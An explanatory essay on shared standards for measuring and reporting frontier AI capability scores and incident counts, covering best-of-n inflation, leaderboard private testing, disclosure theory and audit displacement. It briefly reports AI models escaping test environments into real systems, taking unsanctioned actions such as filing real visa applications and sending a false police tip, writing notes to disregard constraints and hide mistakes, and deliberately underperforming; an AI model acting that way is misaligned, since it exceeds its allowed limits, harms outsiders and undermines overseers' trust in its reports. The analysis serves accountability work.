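# Shared Standards for Measuring and Reporting Frontier AI Capability and Incidents

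## What capability and incident figures are, and who gains from bending them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models. Public debate about them relies on capability figures, which describe what a model can do, and incident figures, which describe how often AI systems do harm. Developers publish many of these figures. Governments, international bodies, research groups and volunteer projects publish the rest, and most of them choose their own definitions and methods.

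A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, which yields a score, a rate or a judgement. The Remote Labor Index, for example, tests AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's launch page for its newest models, reports that Fable 5.2 met that standard on 41.3% of projects.

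An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or took a harmful action, though each law or database defines the term differently. An incident report records what the system did, when, and whom it affected. On July 18, 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If the model had filled in the form but not sent it, the event would have been a near miss, which is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

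### From a test run to a headline

A score like 41.3% depends on a series of decisions, including which test to use and what counts as success, and whoever reports the score makes most of them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the group's standard for an employee. Two of the six, Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, hold the top places on Epoch's index of general capability, so a headline could accurately describe them as either top of the index or below the standard of an employee.

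A capability figure can also depend on which version of the model is tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations it has approved. Fable could therefore score lower on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, because a refusal can look like ignorance. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists distinguishing refusals from real limits in capability among the practices that make comparisons accurate.

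A capability figure also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts that a tester uses to draw out a model's best performance. Elicitation includes the harness, the software that gives the model tools, runs its actions and records the result during a test. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 first of 74 models, with an index score of 65. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model, at its maximum setting, wrote 275 million tokens (fragments of words) to complete the index and cost $26.54 per task. The median for comparable models was 72.8 million tokens. A customer who runs the model on a cheaper setting may get worse performance than the score of 65 suggests.

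The reporter also decides which runs to keep. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry ministry, describes a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. If the model's true success rate is 83%, the standard error on 100 questions is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100), or about 3.8 percentage points. If the model is then tested on five fresh sets of 100 questions, the best of the five scores will average about 87%. A developer can therefore gain about four points, without inventing any data, by publishing only the best set. ISED uses 83 and 87 as its example of two scores that may give no statistical reason to prefer one model to the other.

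Incident figures depend on similar decisions, but someone has to find the events first. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) counts three incidents because four of the six runs involved the same organisation, but counting each run as an incident would have been equally accurate.

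Other counts are just as loose about what qualifies as one incident. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, saw Claude Mythos 5 take unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) treats the nine as one incident. In September OpenAI issued six reports of worrying model behaviour alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy on what it will disclose. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) counts each report as one incident. Yet one report covers a behaviour that occurred 27 times, in which a model in training left notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. Another covers notes about concealing mistakes, which OpenAI said had occurred "many"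 times. Comparing Anthropic's three with OpenAI's six therefore shows almost nothing about which company's models misbehave more.

Incident counts depend on labels as much as on units. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic classed the Philadelphia tip among "unintended actions", which it judged to have had minimal real-world impact and to be much less severe than its earlier "incidents". The same disclosure covered a model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks this looks much like a "control incident" as three US agencies defined the term in October. Their guidance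 covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. A count of what Anthropic calls incidents therefore excludes the visa applications, while a count under the federal guidance would probably include them, as either one event or twenty.

Even the date used to count an incident is a choice. The model sent the Philadelphia tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard of it in early October. A third-quarter count includes the case if incidents are dated by when they happened, but not if they are dated by notification.

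People who compile other people's reports make their own decisions about what to include and how to classify it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that takes submissions from anyone, includes a broad range of events. For example, Incident 1697 in *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* concerns a police officer who used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to sort the database's entries by type of harm. One entry can fall under several types, so adding up the categories counts some incidents more than once.

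### Bending, error and disagreement

Strategic inflation means choosing definitions, tests or samples so that a published figure is higher than a neutral method would give, and strategic understatement means doing the same to get a lower figure. A neutral method here is roughly the one that someone with no stake in the answer would have picked before seeing any results. Both practices are hard to identify because every statement behind the figure can be true, as when a developer publishes the best of five scores it actually got.

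Fabrication, which is cruder than understatement, means reporting results from runs that never took place or denying events that did. A developer that finds ten incidents and publishes the four mildest as "examples" is understating the problem, but if it claims to have found only four, it is lying, and anyone with access to its records can prove it.

An outsider may be unable to tell an honest error from deliberate understatement. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its July search had missed a set of transcripts, the logs of what a model did in each run. It had found them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and they contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found no other incident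 of similar or greater severity. Anthropic also withdrew its July diagnosis, which had placed the incidents closer to a failure of the test set-up than to misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of ends or methods its developer did not intend. In September it attributed them to reckless behaviour and biased reasoning in the models, and called both misalignment.

Both July mistakes made the company look better. It corrected them publicly and against its own interest, which is a fairly good reason to think they weren't deliberate. But nobody could have known that from the July page alone, and the missing transcripts came to light because an outside investigator was about to look.

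Figures can differ even when nobody has erred or bent them, because one official count can include a breach that another leaves out. GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recounts in its brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities of the same event. A choice is strategic if the reporter would have chosen differently had the result pointed the other way. Outsiders can rarely observe this directly, but they can see when a definition changes after the results are in or a method varies with the audience.

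### Who gains from which direction

Developers have an interest in showing customers and investors high capability scores. Anthropic's launch page for Fable 5.2 lists the model's results next to its prices. The page appeared on November 9, 2026, after the company filed in October to sell shares to the public. Customers and prospective investors can therefore use the scores to decide whether to pay for the model or buy the shares, though this does not show that the scores are inflated.

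When dealing with regulators, developers can instead benefit from low scores. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), a paper on detecting models that underperform on purpose, says that as AI becomes more capable, providers have stronger reasons to understate what their models can do to avoid restrictions. Developers' own safety policies create a similar incentive, because many tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities named in advance, such as giving novices significant help with biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum describes a common shortcut in which a developer shows that a new model scores consistently lower than an older one already judged safe. A low score in this comparison can spare the developer both further testing and costly safeguards.

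A developer can widen the gap between the two kinds of score only so far. The Forum recommends general tests of reasoning and science for this kind of comparison because they correlate with skill in specialised fields, including dangerous ones. A model that leads every public science ranking but does poorly on a biological-risk test will therefore raise questions, though these may be hard to resolve. A theorem in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) is analogous. It shows that testing can refute an AI agent's false claim that it can tell two things apart, but no test of behaviour can refute its false claim that it cannot.

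Developers mostly gain from low incident counts. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, what engineers knew and when the company found out, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. GovAI recommends piloting legal protection for developers that report early and candidly, which makes sense only if candour can hurt them. Forlini notes that OpenAI's framework is voluntary, so the company is free to withhold cases, and that researchers and journalists had made some incidents public before OpenAI did. Diligence also puts a company at a disadvantage, because one that searches 481 million transcripts has far more chances to find something embarrassing than one that waits for complaints. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both published unflattering cases that no law seems to have forced them to disclose, so developers must also gain something from a reputation for openness.

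Campaigners for stricter rules may gain from high incident counts, as may agencies whose budgets depend on the size of the problem, but the evidence for this is thinner. The nearest documented case is mild. The OECD's *AI Incidents*, a web page presenting its press-based incident monitor, acknowledges that cases in the media are probably a small subset of the total, yet cites an "exponential increase" in them to support the need for monitoring. Press reports can increase because journalists become more interested, even if incidents do not become more common.

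Outside evaluators also have interests, especially if a developer pays them or controls their access to its models. ISED asks evaluators to disclose these relationships with their results.

### The parts of a shared standard

Proposals for a shared standard tend to conflate three things that can be adopted separately. Classification is the rule for what counts and in which category. A common method is a single measurement procedure that every reporter must follow. In an audit, someone other than the reporter checks a reported figure against evidence.

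Suppose every developer adopts the federal definition of a control incident, but one searches all its transcripts every week and another investigates only when an outsider complains. Even if both apply the definition faithfully, the careless company will report fewer incidents. If all developers run the same search over the same kinds of transcript but have no agreed classification, they will find comparable events, and one will record as an "unintended action" what another records as an "incident". Even if they share both the definition and the search, readers have only each company's word that it ran the search and reported everything it found.

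An audit alone is not enough to stop a company from bending its figures. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to staff and a wide range of transcripts. Such an investigation can establish whether the events happened as Anthropic described them. But an audit could also correctly confirm that a figure is accurate under a definition a company wrote to suit itself.

Capability scores can be divided into the same parts. Classification settles what counts as a solved task or a dangerous level of skill. A common method fixes the elicitation, the harness and the number of attempts, and an auditor reruns the test or inspects the logs. Under ISED's guide, evaluators state their purpose, methods, model settings and uncertainty but choose the settings themselves, so two evaluators could follow it fully and still publish scores that should not be compared.

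The same guide warns that overly rigid approaches risk encouraging gaming. One possible form is displacement, in which misreporting moves from a category that is fixed and audited to one that is not. Suppose a developer has ten control incidents in a year but reports only six. A regulator then fixes the definition and has auditors check every control incident on the developer's list, but nothing else. The developer now reports all ten events but files four as near misses or as prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in the material a model reads. The federal guidance does not treat an adversary's instructions as the primary cause of a control incident, so labeling an event a prompt injection takes it off the list. The auditors find that the six listed incidents are reported correctly, but four events are still misreported, as many as before the standard.

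Displacement can also be partial. If the developer relabels two of the four incidents and reports the other two correctly, the standard has halved the misreporting, which may well make the standard worthwhile. A shared standard should therefore be judged by whether it reduces total misreporting, including in the categories nobody checks, or only moves it into those categories. Published counts alone can't show which has happened, because displacement would produce fewer control incidents and more near misses, and so would better safeguards that stopped more failures just in time.

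## What theory predicts when one category is fixed and audited

Economic research that predates AI incident counts supports two opposing predictions about a shared standard. Disclosure theory, which studies when people choose to reveal private information, suggests that the standard would make reporters more candid. Work on incentives suggests that reporters would shift their effort, or their dishonesty, to whatever the standard leaves out. The predictions rest on different assumptions, which indicate roughly when each should hold.

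### When silence counts as bad news

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more when the buyer orders more. The salesman may conceal any of the data but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom proves that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour, the salesman reveals all the data that matter to the purchase, including the unfavourable results.

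Suppose five developers have models that solve 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% of the tasks in a standard test, and customers know these five scores but not which model has which score. If nobody publishes, customers will assume the average of 70% for each model, so the developers at 80 and 90 gain by publishing. The three that stay silent now average 60%, which gives the developer at 70 a reason to publish, and then the developer at 60. Only the developer at 50 has nothing to gain, but customers can infer its score because it is the only one that hasn't published. Economists call this process unravelling.

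Milgrom's proof is more general. The salesman can always report everything exactly, so he will choose a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer with an estimate of quality at least as high as the truth would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives will not overestimate on average. Since the buyer's estimate is never too low, it can never be too high either, or the average would be too high. The salesman stays honest because the buyer assumes that anything missing is as bad as it could be.

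If this carried over to AI, a regulator could get candid reports with fairly little effort. It would need to make figures checkable and gaps visible, and competition for customers' trust would provide much of the remaining pressure to be candid.

### What fails without a common method

Milgrom notes that the buyer in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Customers of AI developers usually can't. If they know that a published score is the best of five runs, they can allow for the luck in it, but otherwise they can't tell it from the score of a single run. Milgrom mentions that the amount of data may itself be unverifiable, but leaves that possibility for others to explore.

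The audience may also be unsure whether the reporter knows anything. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that unravelling then breaks down. A developer that publishes no result on biological weapons may have disliked what it found or never run the test. As long as some developers haven't run it, those with bad results can hide among them. A standard that lists the required tests prevents this, because a developer without a result has visibly broken the rule.

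Unravelling also requires everyone to rank results the same way. Milgrom calls one result more favourable than another if it would leave anybody more optimistic about quality, whatever they believed beforehand. AI scores often don't meet this condition when developers use different methods. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving any given task on each attempt. If its developer allows three independent attempts and counts any success, the model will score 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. A better model that solves 60% of tasks on each attempt will look worse if its developer allows only one. Customers who know that methods differ can't assume that a higher score means a better model. They can't infer much from a developer's silence either, since they don't know which results it would want to hide.

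Limited attention weakens disclosure further. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the most favourable pieces. The buyer assumes that the hidden pieces are no better than the worst one shown, so he isn't fooled, but he learns less than he would from full disclosure. A developer choosing which benchmarks to put on a launch page is in much the same position. A common method could fix the selection of benchmarks in advance.

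A common method cannot satisfy some of the conditions. Milgrom's salesman always wants the buyer's estimate to be higher, and the buyer knows it, whereas a developer may want customers to think its model is highly capable and regulators to think it is less so. A developer that says nothing about its model's hacking skill could therefore be hiding that the model is embarrassingly bad at hacking or that it is alarmingly good.

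Publishing can also be costly, for instance if a candid incident report helps a plaintiff. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, study several senders who try to influence one audience. They find that, under some conditions, if concealment is costly, each sender reveals more when the others reveal more, but if disclosure is costly, each reveals less. When disclosure is costly, adding another sender can leave the audience worse off. Legal protection for early and candid reporters therefore has some theoretical support, because it directly lowers the cost of disclosure.

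### Pressure on one measure

Unravelling can happen only in the categories that a standard makes checkable and comparable. The case against a standard concerns the other categories, and its best-known version comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The economist Charles Goodhart, who gives his account in *Goodhart's law* (2018), concluded that any observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

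Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the original relationship can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when people collected the data. But Goodhart describes his remark as a humorous throwaway line, based on limited observation and without deeper analysis. He also points out that authorities that set a target often want to show they have met it, and may go easy on a regulated party that manipulates the result.

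Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, applies a similar idea to social statistics. The more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. Campbell compared voting figures with census figures in Chicago. Elaborate precautions protected the vote count and few protected the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while politicians had made little use of the census. He described the evidence for his law as mostly anecdotal. Still, the example is a reason not to judge a figure by how heavily it is audited, since audits tend to be heaviest where the temptation to cheat is greatest.

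Neither law predicts whether total misreporting goes up or down. Answering that requires a model of what people do with the effort or dishonesty they withdraw from the measured category. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides such a model for effort. An agent divides attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The paper's leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

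In the simplest case there is one measured task and one unmeasured task. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on each. Let C₂₂ be the rate at which extra effort on the unmeasured task gets harder as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ the rate at which it gets harder as the agent does more of the measured one. If the measurement is exact, the best reward per unit of measured effort is

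B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

Suppose B₁ and B₂ both equal 1. If the tasks don't compete for the agent's attention, C₁₂ is zero and the employer should pay the full value of 1. If C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the best reward falls to 0.5. If C₁₂ equals C₂₂, so that an hour on one task is an hour lost to the other, the best reward is zero, even though the measurement is perfect.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can measure delay but can't measure the contractor's care or attention to detail, and a bonus would draw effort away from both. Commercial construction contracts often do include such clauses, which they attribute to commercial buyers' ability to specify and monitor quality. This part of the theory favours broad standards, because a regulator can put pressure on one category more safely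 when it can measure more of the others.

The model applies to AI reporting even if every developer is honest. A safety team that spends a month documenting control incidents for an auditor has less time to search its logs for near misses. The published count of near misses may then fall because the team searched less. This is less of a problem for a developer that can easily hire more staff, because the two jobs compete less for the same hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

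### Complying, breaking the rule or disguising the figures

*Good, Bad or Ugly?* (Milesi-Ferretti, 2000) models deliberate misreporting by governments subject to a fiscal rule, such as the European Union's limit of 3% of GDP on annual budget deficits. The rule applies to the measured deficit, which can differ from the true one because governments can use some creative accounting. For example, a government may record a subsidy to a loss-making state company as a purchase of shares, which doesn't count towards the deficit. In the model, the chance of detection depends on how much the government misreports and how transparent its budget is.

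*It Isn't Just about Greece* (Alt, Lassen and Wehner, 2014) describes three options for a government that expects to exceed the deficit limit, and the drawbacks of each. The government can cut the deficit, which may anger voters. It can break the rule openly and risk a penalty. Or it can disguise the deficit, which avoids both problems for now but may hurt the government later if debts pile up or the deception is discovered. A developer whose model is about to cross a danger threshold has similar options. It can make the model less dangerous, admit that the model has crossed the threshold and pay for the safeguards, or manipulate the test.

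The choice between compliance and disguise depends largely on how much harm a government would suffer if caught and how much harm real compliance would do. *What do deficits tell us about debt?* (von Hagen and Wolff, 2006) summarises the theory this way: creative accounting is less likely when being caught would do the government more harm, mainly to its reputation, and more likely when real compliance would be more harmful, as in a recession, when cutting the deficit does the most economic damage. The paper also found signs of creative accounting in European debt data.

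*Moral Hazard in an Economic Union* (Alt, Lassen and Wehner, 2012) quotes Milesi-Ferretti's main proposition that, for a given cost of violating the rule, the rule induces more real adjustment when the budget is more transparent. The adjustment therefore depends on how easily outsiders can see the places where a government might hide spending, and a stricter deficit limit does little by itself to expose them.

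As von Hagen and Wolff explain, the model also implies that more transparency is desirable only when there is very little to begin with. When transparency is already high, increasing it would stop governments from letting the deficit rise in a recession, which is often the right policy. Creative accounting then limits the harm from a badly designed rule. The same could happen in AI. If a definition of "incident" included misbehaviour in tests designed to provoke it, strict enforcement might discourage developers from running the tests, and a little relabelling might do less harm than full compliance.

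One response is to fix a broader total. *Present-biased Government, Creative Accounting and a Pitfall in Balanced Budget Rules* (De Castro-Valderrama, 2021) models a government that can evade a cap on its deficit but not a cap on its total debt, because borrowing kept out of the deficit still adds to the debt. For AI incidents, the equivalent would be a count of every unauthorised action by a model, whatever label the developer gives it. But a broad total can also be manipulated. *From Deficits to Debt and Back* (Buti, Nogueira Martins and Turrini, 2007) models governments that can use one accounting item to make the deficit look smaller and another to make the debt look smaller, and that choose both together with the deficit itself.

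### A two-category illustration

A small example shows when an audit should shift misreporting elsewhere and when it should reduce it. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any developer's behaviour.

Suppose a developer can distort an audited figure by x and an unaudited figure by y, at a cost of ax²/2 and uy²/2 respectively, including effort and the risk of getting caught. The marginal cost of distortion is therefore ax in the audited category and uy in the unaudited one. A tougher audit raises a, assuming the auditor wants to find problems, which may depend on who pays the auditor.

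Suppose first that each unit of distortion earns the developer a constant reward b, perhaps because each extra benchmark point wins a few more customers. The developer will distort each figure until the next unit costs as much as it earns, so x = b/a and y = b/u. With b = 5 and both a and u equal to 1, it distorts each figure by 5, for a total of 10. If an audit raises a from 1 to 9, x falls to about 0.6 and y stays at 5, so the total falls to about 5.6. The audit displaces no distortion into the unaudited category because it does not change what the developer gains or risks there.

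Suppose the developer must reach a fixed total T, for example because its honest result is ten points on the wrong side of a threshold. It will minimize its costs by choosing the mix at which another unit costs the same in either category, which gives x = Tu/(a + u). With T = 10, the developer again starts with 5 in each category. After the same audit, x falls to 1, which would look like an 80% improvement to someone who saw only the audited figure. But y rises to 9, so the total is still 10. The developer's costs have risen from 25 to 45, and nobody has received more honest information.

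Fixing the total is an extreme assumption because it rules out real compliance. Suppose the developer can also close part of the gap through genuine improvement, z, at a cost of kz²/2, with k equal to 1. Before the audit it closes a third of the gap by each method, so distortion totals about 6.7. Afterwards x is about 0.5, y and z are both about 4.7, and distortion totals 5.3. Half of what left the audited category has moved to the unaudited one, and half has become real improvement. In general the displaced share is k/(u + k), so if genuine improvement is nine times as costly as distorting the unaudited figure, 90% of what leaves the audited category moves to the unaudited one. If the auditor checks both categories, so that a and u are both 9 while k remains 1, total distortion falls to about 1.8. This result resembles Milesi-Ferretti's proposition.

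The developer may also give up on the target. Suppose that getting under the line is worth 30 to the developer and that genuine improvement is impossible. Before the audit, closing a ten-point gap by distortion costs 25, so the developer does it. After the audit it costs 45, so the developer accepts the consequences of missing the target and distorts nothing. A developer with an eight-point gap would still distort, because its cost after the audit is only 28.8, and it would raise y from 4 to 7.2. The audit therefore deters developers far from the line but leads those near it to distort the unaudited category more.

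A shared risk of detection can change these results in either direction. An auditor who checks one figure may happen to find problems with another, much as Anthropic found its missing transcripts while preparing material for METR. Suppose the audit that raises a to 9 also raises u to 3. Under a steady reward, y falls from 5 to about 1.7. Under the fixed total with no alternative, y rises only to 7.5 instead of 9, and the total remains 10.

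But suspicion may instead grow with total distortion, so that distorting one figure makes it riskier to distort the other. Adding a cost of xy/2 represents this. Under a steady reward of 5, the developer now distorts each category by about 3.3 before the audit. After the audit, x falls to 0.3 and y rises to 4.9, because reducing distortion in the audited figure makes it less risky to distort the other. Displacement can therefore occur under a steady reward too, though in this case total distortion still falls, from 6.7 to 5.1.

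### Release thresholds, reporting thresholds and leaderboards

The clearest AI example of a target is a release threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which a developer's safety policy requires costly safeguards. A developer whose model is slightly above the threshold gains a lot by getting its score below it and almost nothing by lowering the score further. If a standard fixes the questions and audits the marking but leaves elicitation to the developer, we should expect weaker elicitation from developers near the threshold. The temptation would be greater if the safeguards were very expensive or if removing the dangerous capability also damaged the product.

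Reporting thresholds are harder to classify. A developer can hide any single event only once, but over a year it might gain about the same from each incident it keeps out of the count, which looks like a steady reward. Suppose the developer gains 5 from hiding an event, but loses 2 if it leaves the event off the list or 3 if it relabels it as a near miss. It leaves the event off. If an audit raises the loss from omission to 9, the developer relabels the event instead, and will report it properly only if the loss from relabelling also rises above 5. Displacement is likely here even without a yearly target, because omission and relabelling are substitutes. It will usually be partial, because some events, such as an intrusion the victim has already made public, are much harder to relabel than others.

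Customers who compare scores on a leaderboard may reward each additional point, but a developer that wants first place needs to beat a particular rival. Suppose developers A and B have equally good models, and A has inflated its score by ten points. B needs ten points of inflation to draw level. If an auditor checks only B, B still needs those ten points and will look for them in whatever the auditor doesn't check, such as the harness or the number of attempts. If the same audit applies to both and cuts A's inflation to 5.6 points, B needs only 5.6. This is a good argument for a shared standard, but it depends on how much more first place is worth than second. If the difference is large, both developers may keep inflating the unaudited part of their scores in response to each other.

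## How far a capability score depends on the reporter's choices

A reporter can skew a capability score only as much as the score varies when the same model is tested with different methods. Several recent studies measure this variation. In one of them, changing the scoring rule alone produces very different figures from the same answers.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered them repeatedly. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and all five scored 100% on a lenient measure that allows four tries. A strict measure credits a model with a family only if it gets every variant right on every run. On that measure, the five averaged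 85.8% and the best scored 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The developer of a top model could therefore publish 100%, about 97% or about 86%, and each figure would be true. A programmer who can check an answer and ask again may care most about the lenient measure, while a company that wants to process invoices without supervision needs the strict one. Readers can't work out one figure from another. If a model got 97% of answers right and its mistakes fell at random, it would get all 16 answers in a family (four variants, each run four times) right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top models did much better, so their mistakes must cluster on particular questions.

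The choice of questions also affects the score. The team kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The 86% is therefore a score on easy questions that models have failed, and it would probably be higher on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a developer that left out the picture questions could report a much higher score. The team works at Google, which might have had a reason to tilt the test towards its own models, but *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a rival's model came first.

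### The best of ten runs

A reporter who keeps the questions and the scoring rule fixed can still publish only the best run. Doing so added about four points in the earlier example of five sets of 100 questions. Suppose instead that a model's true success rate is 80% and the test has 400 questions, so scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The developer runs the test ten times, with fresh questions of the same difficulty each time, and publishes the best score.

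The chance that all ten scores fall below a given level is the chance that a single score does, raised to the tenth power. Since 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5, the best of the ten has an even chance of exceeding a level that a single run falls below 93.3% of the time. On a normal distribution, that level is 1.50 standard deviations above the mean. The average best score is slightly higher, at 1.54 standard deviations, because occasional runs score very high. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the developer will on average publish a score of about 83%, which is 3 points too high.

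Reporting the best of several runs inflates a score, but extra runs soon add little to the inflation. The best of two runs is about 1.1 points too high on average, and the best of 50 is about 4.5 points too high. A longer test helps more, because quadrupling the number of questions halves the spread of scores between runs and so halves the inflation.

The calculation changes if the developer tests ten versions of a model that differ in ability. Suppose their true abilities have a standard deviation of 2 points and luck adds another 2. The combined spread is about 2.8 points, so the best observed score will be about 4.4 points above the average version. Roughly half of that lead is real, because the developer has found a better version, and the other half is luck that will disappear when someone tests the model again. In the best-documented case of selective reporting, the main dispute is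 over how much of the lead is real.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. The study used about two million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The researchers also collected 5,800 contests in early 2025 to look for unreleased models that companies were testing under false names.

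"The Leaderboard Illusion" traced 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena's main leaderboard to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, the startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. The site showed providers their private scores but did not require them to publish every one, so a company could test many variants and release the one that scored highest.

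To see how much multiple entries might raise a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper's text also reports simulated gains of about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 from testing 20. The expected best score can't fall as the number of variants rises, so either at least one of these figures is wrong or they come from different assumptions.

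LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily, and that the size of the gain depends on that spread. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. It also points out that the scores of the identical copies have overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them is noise.

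LMArena is right about the simulation, but the point about noise doesn't count against the paper's main claim, because a company exploits noise when it publishes the best of several scores. The identical copies had confidence intervals of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of nearly 11. With that standard error, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible with more votes. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how many votes each variant receives before the company chooses. If a company chose after 1,000 votes instead of 3,000, LMArena's 11 points would become about 19.

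Singh and colleagues' second concern is that companies with many models on the site also receive more of its data. They estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the total. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard scores correlate very closely with Arena scores, but that relationship might not hold for models trained on Arena data. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a certain style of test, but not how much this would raise its score with human voters.

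Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. LMArena depends on its reputation for fairness. The two sides also disagree about whether all providers had the same opportunity to test unreleased models. LMArena says that its policy on these models had been public since March 2024 and that it had helped Cohere test nine of them in 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. The researchers believe that only some providers knew they could test several variants at once.

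In May 2025, LMArena (2025) wrote into its policy that any provider may test multiple variants, and promised to publish the votes behind the leaderboard and a list of retired models. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the winner's score would be marked "provisional" until that model had 2,000 new votes. By April 2026 LMArena, renamed Arena, had extended the label to any model tested anonymously before release, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

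New votes correct the inflation that luck adds to a selected score, though perhaps slowly. If Arena pools old votes with new ones, a score based on 3,000 private votes and 2,000 public ones will keep three-fifths of its original inflation. Until then, the label at least warns readers. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including permanent publication of every score and a limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither measure. Providers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its rating has settled.

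### Harness and budget

Better elicitation can also raise a score. Unlike the luck in a best-of-ten result, this gain should reappear when someone else repeats the test with the same set-up. The higher score may be the more accurate estimate of what the model can do. Problems arise when a reader compares that score with one from a weaker set-up, or when a developer uses a weak set-up to stay below a safety threshold.

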